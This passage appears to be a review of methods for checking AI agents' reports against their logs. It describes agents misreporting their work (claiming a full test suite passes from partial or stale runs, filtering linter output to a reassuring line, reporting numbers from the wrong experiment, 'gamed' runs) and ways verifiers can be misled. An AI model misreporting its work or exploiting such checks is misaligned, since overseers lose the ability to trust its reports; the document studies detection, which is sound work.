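There is good evidence that agent logs contain repeated material. *TraceLite* (2026) found that when GPT-5.6-Luna carried out coding tasks, 41.75% of tool outputs overlapped with at least one other output in the same log. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) inspected 100 logs from another coding agent and found unnecessary material in almost all of them. The most typical repetition came from the agent's file-editing tool.

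In the parser example, "parser.py" would probably appear in most of the eight entries without anyone planting it, because the issue mentions the file, the failing tests point to it, and the directory listing includes it. An agent that chose citations by matching words would have little reason to cite the edit at E3 rather than the listing at E7. The best match for the claim that the full test suite passes would be E4, which contains both "tests" and "pass". Word matching would therefore produce the misattributed report even if the agent did not intend to mislead.

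Agents may do better than this. An agent chose the actions in its log and may remember their order, while a RAG model receives passages it has never seen before. Most of the experiments also used small models, and stronger ones may match citations to claims by meaning more reliably. A verifier could test whether agents do better by planting decoy entries in a copy of a log.

A RAG model may also have learned a fact such as the capital of Germany in training, and so know it without the passages, but no model can have learned in training whether today's tests passed. An agent that doesn't take the result from its log can only infer it from its plan or from what usually happens after an edit. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a model would give the same answer without a user's suggestion, it independently corroborates the user. In an agent's report, the same behaviour is a warning sign,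 because if the agent would write "the tests pass" even with every record of the tests removed, the statement is no evidence about the code.

### Does use matter once support holds?

If a verifier has established that a cited entry supports a claim about the state of the work, such as "the tests pass", that may be enough for a user deciding whether to merge a change, regardless of how the agent came to cite the entry. Researchers often write a sentence from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and readers don't object as long as the reference is right.

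This argument depends on the quality of the support check. Suppose one agent reads its log before writing, and 1% of its claims are false. A second agent writes what it expects to be true and then searches for matching entries, and 10% of its claims are false. Suppose also that a verifier catches 87% of false claims, about the recall Yang and colleagues measured for their detector, and rejects no true ones. About 0.13% of the first agent's approved claims would then be false, compared with 1.4% of the second's. A user who sees only approved claims would still have reason to prefer the first agent.

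The true gap may be larger, because the calculation assumes that the verifier catches both agents' errors equally well. The second agent picks citations because they resemble the claim, so its errors come with evidence that looks right, and a lenient verifier is most likely to miss those errors.

Other claims concern what the agent did and why. If an agent writes "I checked before deploying", a verifier can test the order by comparing the positions of the two log entries and confirming that both concern the same build. But a reader will also take the sentence to mean that the agent deployed because the check had succeeded, which may be false even when the order is right.

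Sometimes the log can also show whether the deployment depended on the check. If the agent ran both steps in one shell command joined by a semicolon, the deployment would have gone ahead even if the check had failed. With a double ampersand, it could run only after the check succeeded. A citation to the semicolon command supports the claim that the check ran first but undermines the assurance that readers take from that claim.

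More often, an agent runs the check, receives the result and then starts the deployment with a separate call. The log shows the order and the successful result, but not whether the agent took the result into account. To find out, someone would have to replay the session with a failing check and see whether the agent still deployed.

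## How can a verifier test whether a log entry supports a claim?

An agent that reaches its conclusion first and looks for evidence afterwards does most harm when the support check misses its mistakes. Reading a claim next to the cited entry and asking whether they match will miss some of them. A more thorough check has six steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
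2. Classify each claim by the kind of fact it states, such as an action, an order of events or the current state of a file.
3. Fetch the cited entries from the log itself, not from the agent's quotations of it.
4. Check that the entries concern the same object and version as the claim, at the right time and under the same conditions.
5. Judge whether the entries, taken together, establish everything the claim states.
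6. Return one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecided.

Recent systems carry out most of these steps, although their developers built them to grade or monitor agents' work, not to check the citations in agents' reports.

### The procedure on the parser example

The misattributed report claims that "the full test suite passes" and cites E4, which records 14 targeted tests, all passing. The verifier classifies this as a claim about a test result for the current code and fetches E4. E4 doesn't establish the claim because it covers only targeted tests, not the full suite. The verdict should be undecided, because the log doesn't show the suite failing after the fix either, and the three failures at E2 came before it.

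That verdict is right, but it does not account for the later edit at E6, which the agent did not cite. Suppose the agent had written "the 14 targeted tests pass" and cited E4. A verifier that reads only E4 would return "supported", even though nobody has run those tests on the code the agent pushed.

The careful report does worse under the same rule. E4 shows that 14 tests passed, but the report's statements about the order of events and the full suite depend on entries it doesn't cite. A verifier limited to the cited entries would therefore mark two honest admissions as undecided, so the agent would have done better to omit them.

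The agent could solve one of these problems by also citing E6, but it can't cite an entry for something that didn't happen. So the third step needs an exception. After fetching the cited entries, the verifier should run whatever searches the type of claim requires. It should look for later changes to the same files if the claim is about the current state of the code, and search the whole log if the claim is that something never happened.

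### What each kind of claim needs

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier that grades an agent's run against a list of criteria. One model searches the log and the final state of the agent's environment, then proposes short claims, each with an evidence type and a pointer to a source. A separate component rejects any claim whose pointer is missing or doesn't suit the evidence type. Otherwise, it fetches the source and tests the claim against it. The citations it checks come from Sauron's own model rather than from the agent being graded, but citations in an agent's report have much the same form.

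Sauron has twelve evidence types. The table applies some of the most useful ones to the parser example.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that Sauron requires | Parser example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called a tool, with a given outcome | The entry for the call | "14 targeted tests passed": E4 |
| One event came before another | Exactly two distinct entries | "before the last edit": E4 and E6 |
| The agent never called a tool | A check across all recorded tool calls | "the full suite was not re-run": every test run after E2 |
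| An action took effect | The entry for the action and the resulting state | "the fix is on the branch": E8 and the branch itself |

Under the rule on absence, neither a search that returns no matches nor a shortened view of the log counts as evidence that an event didn't happen, because the event could be in a part of the log that the search or view didn't cover. The absence of a tool call proves only that the agent didn't call that tool. In the parser example, searching for the test tool's name would not be enough, because the agent used that tool at E4. The verifier would have to compare the tests selected in each run.

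For criteria that use words such as "all", "every" or "none", the evidence must cover the whole set. A record that all N items passed is enough, but results for some items are not enough if nothing shows that the list is complete. This rule would reject E4 as evidence that "the full test suite passes", even if the judging model was inclined to accept any passing test.

In Sauron, a program checks exact facts, such as whether a call took place or which of two events came first. Claims that need interpretation go to a model, which receives the claim and the cited source but none of the investigator's reasoning. The model is instructed to judge whether the source fully supports the claim, "with no extrapolation, no assumption about things the source does not show". This is much stricter than the instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC*, under which support for most of a statement is enough. Sauron cuts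 long sources to 12,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end, so the model could miss a failure reported in the middle of a long test output.

Sanayei and colleagues measured each part's contribution on 860 criteria, where the full system had an F1 of 0.96 at detecting criteria that the agent had not met. Removing the model that checks interpretive claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by about a third. Removing the programmed checks made no difference, because there were few exact claims and the model handled them well. A trainer may still want to keep those checks, since an agent's wording can't make a program misread the order of two events.

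In the main test, human annotators graded 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent on 2,586 criteria. Sauron's F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest competitor, and Sauron cost 23% less. Gandalf could inspect the final state but not the log, which explains at least part of the difference. In another test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the 637 faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions.

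One of the thirteen kinds of fault was a sentence in the agent's final message about an action it had never taken. None seems to have involved a real test result from an older version of the code or from only part of a test suite. The 97% is therefore encouraging about invented actions, but it provides little evidence about misattribution.

### Observed state and the agent's own words

Evidence also differs in who produced it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate phones and computers. The verifier divides evidence into two classes. Attested evidence is an observation of the actual state, such as a file's contents, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action. Asserted evidence comes from the agent's account of what it intended and achieved, including its final message and the record of what it tried to do. A screenshot taken before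 an action also counts only as asserted evidence of the action's result.

A verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but that evidence can't by itself show that a requirement is met. In VeriCUA, the software that runs each check assigns the label, so the judging model can't relabel the agent's claim as an observation. In one run, an agent that had to record a single video recorded three clips and claimed to have finished. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run, while both of the other verifiers tested accepted it.

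A log entry often contains both a command the agent wrote and the output the tool returned. In E8, the command shows that the agent tried to push its changes, but a verifier needs the output, or the branch itself, to confirm that the push succeeded.

The table compares VeriCUA with a single model call and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted as successful.

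| Test environment | Single model call | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA abstains when its evidence doesn't show whether a run succeeded, and the scoring treats an abstention as a rejection. This helps keep false positives down, but it also leads VeriCUA to reject more successful runs. On ScienceBoard, it accepted 60.0% of them, while the generated scripts accepted 72.5%. Some of the actual false-positive rates are probably lower than reported, since Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes by the benchmark's evaluator. Those mistakes may have inflated the other verifiers' rates too.

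The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating attested from asserted evidence, because VeriCUA also gathers more evidence than the other two. In a narrower experiment on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted three of 41 failed runs in each case.

The labels depend on how the verifier obtained the evidence, not on who wrote it. An agent could write "all tests pass" into a status file, and if the verifier later read that file, the agent's own words would count as attested evidence. A command that only prints a sentence creates the same problem within the log. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that agent-written text can still mislead Sauron's model-based checks.

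A verifier could reduce this risk by comparing each output with text the agent supplied earlier. If an output only repeats that text, it should count as asserted evidence for everything except the text's existence. The comparison would not catch the agent that filtered its linter's output down to one reassuring line, because the linter did write that line. In such cases, the verifier would have to read the command and check what output the command could have hidden.

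### Relevant, direct and sufficient

Even a genuine observation may prove less than the claim. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, divide this question into three. They tested models as monitors of coding agents, using 100 real sessions. Each monitor had to find a decision that the user should verify and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it. A judge compared the evidence with a reference description of the decision and asked whether it was:

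- valid, meaning that it supports at least one necessary fact and contradicts nothing important;
- direct, meaning that a reader can confirm the fact without relying on events outside the cited evidence;
- sufficient, meaning that it covers every necessary fact as well as the reference evidence does.

E4 is valid evidence for the claim that the full test suite passes, and it directly shows that 14 tests passed, but it isn't sufficient. If E8 contained the push command but no output, it would be valid but indirect evidence that the fix is on the branch, because a reader would have to infer that the push had worked. The linter run at E5 is not valid evidence for either claim.

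If the evidence is insufficient, the agent can add an entry or narrow the claim. If the evidence is indirect, the agent should usually check the result. If the citation is invalid, the agent should remove it. The people and models that prepared the reference answers followed a similar rule: if one or two pieces of evidence couldn't support a statement, they had to narrow or rewrite the statement rather than add redundant evidence.

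The judge also had to distinguish planned from executed actions, attempts from successes, reading from modifying, and claimed from actual verification. Many of the false claims in real agent reports fail to make one of these distinctions. In one case, a coding agent's connection test passed because the software reused a stored response instead of making a live request. The log recorded a real success, but it could not show that the connection worked.

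Choosing good evidence was difficult. Evidence that met all three conditions scored 1, valid evidence that failed either of the other two scored 0.5, and invalid evidence scored 0. Eight models that read the original logs averaged between 0.345 and 0.588. Grouping related log entries before showing them to the models helped seven of the eight, but the best average was only 0.598.

These scores probably make the models look worse at citing than they are. The reference answers came from what users later objected to, so a monitor that picked a different decision and cited perfect evidence for it would score 0. An agent that cites evidence for its own claims doesn't have to guess which claim the judge will check. Indirect and insufficient evidence also both score 0.5. A verifier for agent reports should report them separately, because the agent has to fix them in different ways.

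*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that test software security, divides the work between a program and a model. The program checks whether each cited excerpt is present. The model then decides whether the excerpts establish a reviewer's claim about the run, without knowing the reviewer's score. The model's instructions state that "A present pointer does not by itself make the review claim entailed" and that an excerpt from the agent's report proves only what the report says. Without the second rule, an agent could pass a presence check by citing its own summary.

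This checker examines reviewers' statements about runs. In a separate task, the same model labelled the central claim in each of the agents' own reports as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Two independent runs of the model agreed on this label for 93.6% of 450 reports. Runs of the same model can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only modest evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore had a human expert review all 450 records without seeing the model's decisions.

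### When the right verdict is undecided

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies ideas from professional auditing to the statements that organisations make about their agents. A verifier can check a claim only if someone has specified four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so a verifier cannot check it against a log.

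In an invented case, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues narrow this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. The policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment on a separate authorization server before the agent sends the email.

For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's log has no approval. That single email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, an auditor would need to know that the records include every email in March and that every one complied. Another email has no approval in the surviving records, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor can't determine whether that email complied and must name the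 missing record.

The recent systems handle such gaps differently.

| | Needed to support a claim | Needed to contradict it | If neither is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanayei and colleagues | Verified evidence, covering the whole set where the criterion requires it | Verified evidence against it | Not met, with a note that evidence is missing |
| Sun, Yu and colleagues, with access to the machine | One attested reading of stored state | Two separate checks that refute it | Unknown, and the verifier abstains if this leaves the run unsettled |
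| Chen and colleagues | Facts from outside the report | A decisive conflict with the log | Unverifiable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Every action captured and compliant | One authenticated violation | Undecidable, with the missing record named |

Sauron's rule suits a grader that must pass or fail every criterion. It suits users less well, because they need to respond differently to "the tests failed" than to "nobody ran the tests".

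A verifier may also leave a claim in an agent's report undecided for several reasons. The right entry may exist, but the agent may have cited another one. Or the entry may not exist, but somebody could create it. For the claim about the full test suite, the missing record is a complete run on the version the agent pushed, and a user who knows this can order the run. In other cases, no obtainable record would settle the claim. In the email example, a log can show that someone clicked a confirmation, but not what that person understood. Similarly, when an agent says it "reviewed the code carefully", the log can show which files it opened, but there is no agreed test for "carefully".

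How often a verifier has to return "undecided" depends partly on what the scaffold records. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on recordings of agents using websites. It had enough evidence to decide 33% of runs from screenshots alone, and 75% when it also had a text record of each page's structure. Overall accuracy was 80.0% in both cases because VeriCUA used a quicker model judgement whenever the evidence was insufficient, so the overall score did not show how often it was guessing. Agent logs could also be improved by recording more. If every test entry included the version of the code, a program could detect that E4 was out of date.

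### What a signed log does and does not show

Developers can protect a log with signatures and a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Zhao and colleagues treat valid signatures and matching fingerprints as evidence of integrity (the recorded entries are unchanged), which they distinguish from completeness (every relevant event has an entry).

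To test whether a log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, kept by a system that every relevant action must pass through. In the email case, this is the mail gateway's log. For a coding agent, the repository host could confirm the push at E8, and an external test service could confirm the test runs, but neither would reveal an action that bypassed it.

A verifier can rely on the log's integrity only if someone outside the organisation holds a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's state at a certain time. Without one, an operator who controls both the log and the signing keys could alter an entry and rebuild the chain.

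Signatures let the verifier trust the text of an entry before checking whether it supports the claim, but they don't make the entry relevant or the check any easier. If the scaffold signed all eight entries in the parser example, the verifier could be sure that E4 was authentic, but E4 would still record only 14 tests. The chat confirmation in the email case may also be genuine, but it isn't the approval that the policy requires.

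### Lenient and strict judges

The judging model can also make mistakes. In the human check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a small model erred mostly by accepting claims that a person rejected. This suggests that model judges may accept claims too readily.

Sauron shows the opposite tendency. It disagreed with the human verdict in 65 of 2,586 cases, and Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65. In 48 of them, Sauron had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators. In 34 of those 48, it marked the criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators considered it satisfied overall. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

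The two systems used different models on different tasks, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. But Sauron's checker had to require full support, and the system treated unresolved criteria as unmet, so its design would make it strict. A developer can evidently choose, to some extent, whether a checker errs by being too strict or too lenient.

Strict verification seems better for agents' claims about their own work, because a user may rely on the word "all" when deciding to merge a change. But a very literal verifier will reject ordinary statements that no reader would misunderstand, and an agent trained on its verdicts might fill its reports with qualifications.

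The low error rate also might not hold after training, because the agents in these tests had not learned from Sauron's verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues warn that their planted faults don't establish how Sauron would perform against an agent optimised to exploit it.

### Reading the whole log instead

A trainer could avoid many of these difficulties by ignoring the agent's citations. A judge would receive the report and the whole log, and decide whether each claim was true. FaithDetector works this way. Padded or missing citations then don't affect the judgment, and the judge can see E6 when it considers E4.

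Sauron's tests offer the best comparisons between fetching selected evidence and supplying everything.

| Test | Measure | Selected evidence | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 criteria, same verifier | F1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Relative cost | 1 | 3.03 |
| 637 pairs with planted faults | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| | Cost and time per run | $0.21, 30 seconds | $0.26, 14 seconds |
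| 117 logs of general assistant tasks | Share of known errors located | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 31 logs of coding tasks | Share of known errors located | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The first comparison best isolates the effect of log access, because nothing else changed. Putting the whole log in the prompt raised F1 by 0.01, which could easily be chance, and tripled the cost.

The much larger advantage of selected evidence on the planted faults seems to come mostly from two kinds of fault that required comparing the agent's words or actions with the final state. The whole-log judge in that test was a different system, Autorubric, which makes a single model call and can't inspect that state, and it did very badly on both. On the other eleven kinds, reading the whole log was about as accurate and took half the time, with averages of about 0.94 for Autorubric and 0.95 for Sauron.

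Finding real errors was harder, and Sauron located fewer than half of the known errors in the coding logs. On the assistant and coding tasks, it located many more of the known errors than a judge that read each log in one pass, but it cost about twice as much ($841 against $405 for all 148 logs). Selective fetching saves less on these tasks because deciding that a log contains no error of a certain type can require reading all of it.

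Long logs are also a problem for judges that read the whole log. When Sun, Yan and colleagues gave three models the original session logs, the models cited at least one piece of the reference evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of cases and 42.2% of the longest third. Some of this drop may be because long sessions have more wrong entries to choose from or involve harder decisions.

A stronger model can make up for a simpler method. VeriCUA, using Gemini 3 Flash, judged 87.2% of 1,019 recorded runs correctly. A single call to the same model, which read the last few screenshots, judged 87.0% correctly, and a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% correctly. VeriCUA's extra exploration helped on the 284 hardest runs, where it scored 70.4% and the single call to Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.0%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on those runs without any exploration. VeriCUA used at least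 345,000 tokens per run, while three simpler judges together used at most 35,000. A trainer with a fixed budget might therefore get more from a better model than from a more elaborate search.

None of these comparisons used citations chosen by the agent being checked. They suggest that a judge given the whole log can accurately tell whether claims are true, at least when the log is fairly short, but they can't show whether the agent's citations would help a reader.

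A verifier could check a claim against both the cited entry and the whole log, then compare the results. If the cited entry supports the claim but the whole log doesn't, the evidence may be out of date, as with "the 14 targeted tests pass". If the whole log supports the claim but the cited entry doesn't, the claim is true but badly cited. Suppose the agent says that the fix is on the branch and cites E7. A judge reading the whole log would find the push at E8 and accept the claim, but a user who opened E7 would find a directory listing.

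## How can a checker tell which run a reported number came from?

A misattributed number is harder to spot than a citation that opens a directory listing, because 0.9992 from one run looks just like 0.9992 from another. The best evidence on this mistake comes from research papers written by agents. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the original authors had proposed. They told the agents in advance that every number had to trace to a log entry. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 resulting papers four times. Only 21 papers met every condition of the integrity rubric, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

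In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents had invented such numbers or had measured them but reported them for the wrong experiment. The judge's verdicts point towards the second explanation. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In one typical failure, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320.

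### Numbers from the wrong experiment

To test this explanation, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were traceable, meaning that the agent's files gave the same value for the same quantity. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong source.

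| Mistake | What the paper reported | Where the value occurred in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from another run |
| Wrong method | Accuracy measure of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920 for the baseline |
| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for the control | 0.1437 for a different version of the method |
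| Wrong average | Mean error over three runs | The error from one run, or a different kind of error |
| Unrelated line | A 1.57-fold increase in quantum gates | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Searching the files for a reported value can't catch these mistakes. Such a search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. This result is nearly true by definition, because a number counts as coming from the wrong source only if it occurs in the files. In a more informative test, the researchers shifted 1,351 reported values by seven units in the last decimal place, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example. The search still found 88% of the shifted values somewhere in the files.

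This also weakens the case that the agents had measured most of the unsupported numbers. If nearly nine in ten slightly wrong values appear in the files by chance, many invented numbers would too, and an annotator would label them as coming from the wrong source. Invented numbers could therefore match about as often as the unsupported numbers did (47 of 53). Numbers invented from scratch might match less often, because the slightly wrong values were close to real results, and similar values cluster there.

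The entries that matched are better evidence. A standard deviation in place of a mean, or the baseline's result in place of the new method's, looks like a reporting mistake. The 1.57 seconds looks like a coincidence, and its true origin is unknown. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few numbers matched unrelated lines, which supports their explanation, but they don't give a count for each kind of mistake.

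The labels seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 93.8% of them, although the first researcher had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the first researcher relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source".

Other agents' papers contain unsupported results too. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 papers from five research systems. For one system, the reported scores could be verified in only 42% of its papers. The developers of one of the five systems ran the audit, and their system got a perfect result. The 42% figure doesn't distinguish misattributed scores from invented ones.

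### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does a narrow support check, testing whether a reported number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It uses no learned model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files.

The program first collects the numbers in the paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It saves the words around each number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then collects every value in the agent's result files and logs, along with the words in each value's label and file path. It ignores what the agent wrote itself, such as the paper, the code and any notes.

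Next, it looks for values that round to the reported number. If the paper reports v to d decimal places and a file contains u, they match when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For percentages, the program also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

The program then scores how well the words around each matching value fit the claim. If C is the set of content words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the value in the file, the score is

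s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, then by the square root of the number of words in the claim's set. Suppose the claim has ten content words, the file entry has six, and they share four. Together they have 12 distinct words, so the score is 4 ÷ (3.46 × 3.16), or about 0.37. The program keeps the highest score, S, among the matching entries, excluding bulk data such as long lists of raw values.

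A file with many similar labels could produce a high score by chance, so the program repeats the search with ten decoys. These are false values close to the reported one, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place above and below it. It keeps the claim's words the same and calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) ÷ (1 + number of decoys)

The program certifies the number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If the reported value beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one decoy ties with it, p is 2/11, or about 0.18, so the number fails.

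One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The number has four decimal places, so a value in the files can differ from it by up to 0.00005 and still match. Two values matched. The better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which differs by 0.00003. All four words in the label also appear in the paper's sentence, and the entry scored 0.38. The decoys ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high. The program therefore certified the number, which the annotators had labelled traceable.

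Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that used raw sensor data. That value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. The best-scoring entry was a setting in a training configuration. Its score of 0.11 was just 0.01 below the 0.12 threshold, so the program left the number uncertified. This was correct, because the annotators had labelled the number as coming from the wrong source.

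The checker's design also makes it miss some errors. It skips whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, so it would not have checked the 400 passes through the training data. It would also have nothing to check in the three reports on the parser fix.

It also doesn't use the time when a file was written. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, reruns an experiment and keeps both sets of results under similar names. A number from the old run could match, score well and beat its decoys, even though the paper describes the corrected code. Accepting that match would be the same mistake as citing E4 for tests on the version that the agent edited at E6. The checker can identify the right run only if file names and labels distinguish it from the others.

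### What the checker certifies and what it misses

The researchers fixed both thresholds before labelling any numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of these (92%) were traceable, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. In papers that the researchers set aside until development was over, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. They deliberately included many certified numbers in the labelled sample; across all the papers, the checker certified about 23% of results.

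The next table shows the effect of adding each part of the checker in turn.

| Rule | Results accepted, out of 211 | Traceable, out of 158 | Unsupported, out of 53 | Shifted values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Ignore bulk data | 206 | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| Require a word score of 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Beat all ten decoys | 85 | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

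The checker relies mainly on word overlap to trace real claims. In this sample, the decoy test excludes one unsupported number but also removes 17 traceable ones. The test is much more useful against the shifted values, which are wrong by design. Developers might leave the decoys out if they mainly expect misattribution, but they have reason to keep them if they are worried about invented numbers.

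Most numbers that the checker doesn't certify are also traceable. In the labelled sample, 80 of the 126 uncertified results were. After adjusting for sampling, the share was 57% in one set of papers and 72% in the other. Treating an uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more often than right, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending such numbers to a person for review.

For 13 of 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed, it found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many unrelated words. For 18, a different entry scored higher, often a line in a log. For the other 6, the decoys matched equally well, as happens when a file contains a dense grid of similar results.

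### A model given the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 their labelling guide, the text around each number and the checker's three highest-ranked entries. The table compares the two methods on 129 results not used to tune either one, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Traceable among them | Share of traceable results found |
|---|---|---|---|
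| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The model found far more of the traceable results than the checker did. But 53 of the 211 results were unsupported, and the model accepted 19 of these, all misattributed, while the checker accepted 7.

The model is much more trustworthy than this suggests. In the table, 89% of the results each method accepted were traceable, so a reader who sees only accepted numbers runs about the same risk with either method. The model lets more misattributed numbers through because it accepts more numbers. The two methods work best together, since only one of the 52 results both accepted was unsupported.

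Replacing word overlap with a general measure of similarity in meaning made the checker worse. At comparable precision on the tuning data, that version certified only 21 of the 129 results. Labels in result files often differ by a single abbreviation, such as "std" for standard deviation, which a measure built to recognise paraphrases can easily miss.

### Differences between agents

The checker finished on 99 papers, which contained 14,577 suitable numbers. Many of the other papers had result files too large to process.

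| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity rubric, out of 15 | Numbers certified | Numbers found in no result file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 75.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| Six other agents | 0 | 7.8% to 17.3% | 3.2% to 6.6% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read their files. Their evidence is that the checker certified similar shares of the numbers labelled traceable for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) and for the other agents combined (49%).

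That comparison can't settle the question. In each paper, the researchers aimed to draw about 40% of the labelled numbers from those the checker had certified, which brought the two percentages closer together. The larger results also contradict the argument. The checker certified 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers with 92% precision, so even if every number were traceable, it must have found at least 58% of them, not half. For GPT-6 Astra, the minimum is 70%. The checker evidently finds traceable numbers more easily in some agents' files than in others', perhaps because those agents use more descriptive labels. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap reflects better reporting. GPT-6 Astra's figure also comes from only four papers and 113 numbers.

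Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case because it did well with the judge but poorly with the checker. The judge applied only about 2.4 number-traceability criteria to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge checked a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, and missed weaker numbers elsewhere. They read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable but were in crowded sentences, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and less descriptive file labels would also fit the results.

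### Changing the judge

GPT-6 Astra both judged the papers and wrote the ones that did best. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The judges disagreed on eight papers, and Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of them.

| Developer of the agent | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
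|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, which is some reassurance that GPT-6 Astra didn't simply favour papers by OpenAI's models. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the differences in leniency between groups could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, and Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once.

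The figure of 21 passes in 135 papers is therefore less reliable than it looks. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all four times on 90% of the criteria, but nobody has compared the two judges' disputed verdicts with an expert's.

### Labelling values by where they came from

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, describe a separate method that traces a value through the agent's run instead of comparing labels. They apply it to benchmark tasks with known answers. After a run, the method uses the reference answer to identify which values in the output earned credit, and gives each one of four labels:

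- derived, if it appears in the output of a command the agent ran;
- given, if it came from the prompt or an input file;
- typed, if the agent wrote it by hand;
- ungrounded, if it appears nowhere else in the run.

Model judges review the unclear cases, and a majority of three votes is needed to mark a run as "gamed". This label means that no traceable computation produced the answer, and it doesn't establish intent. On 97 professional tasks, the share of gamed runs ranged from 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's gamed runs by hand and upheld every verdict.

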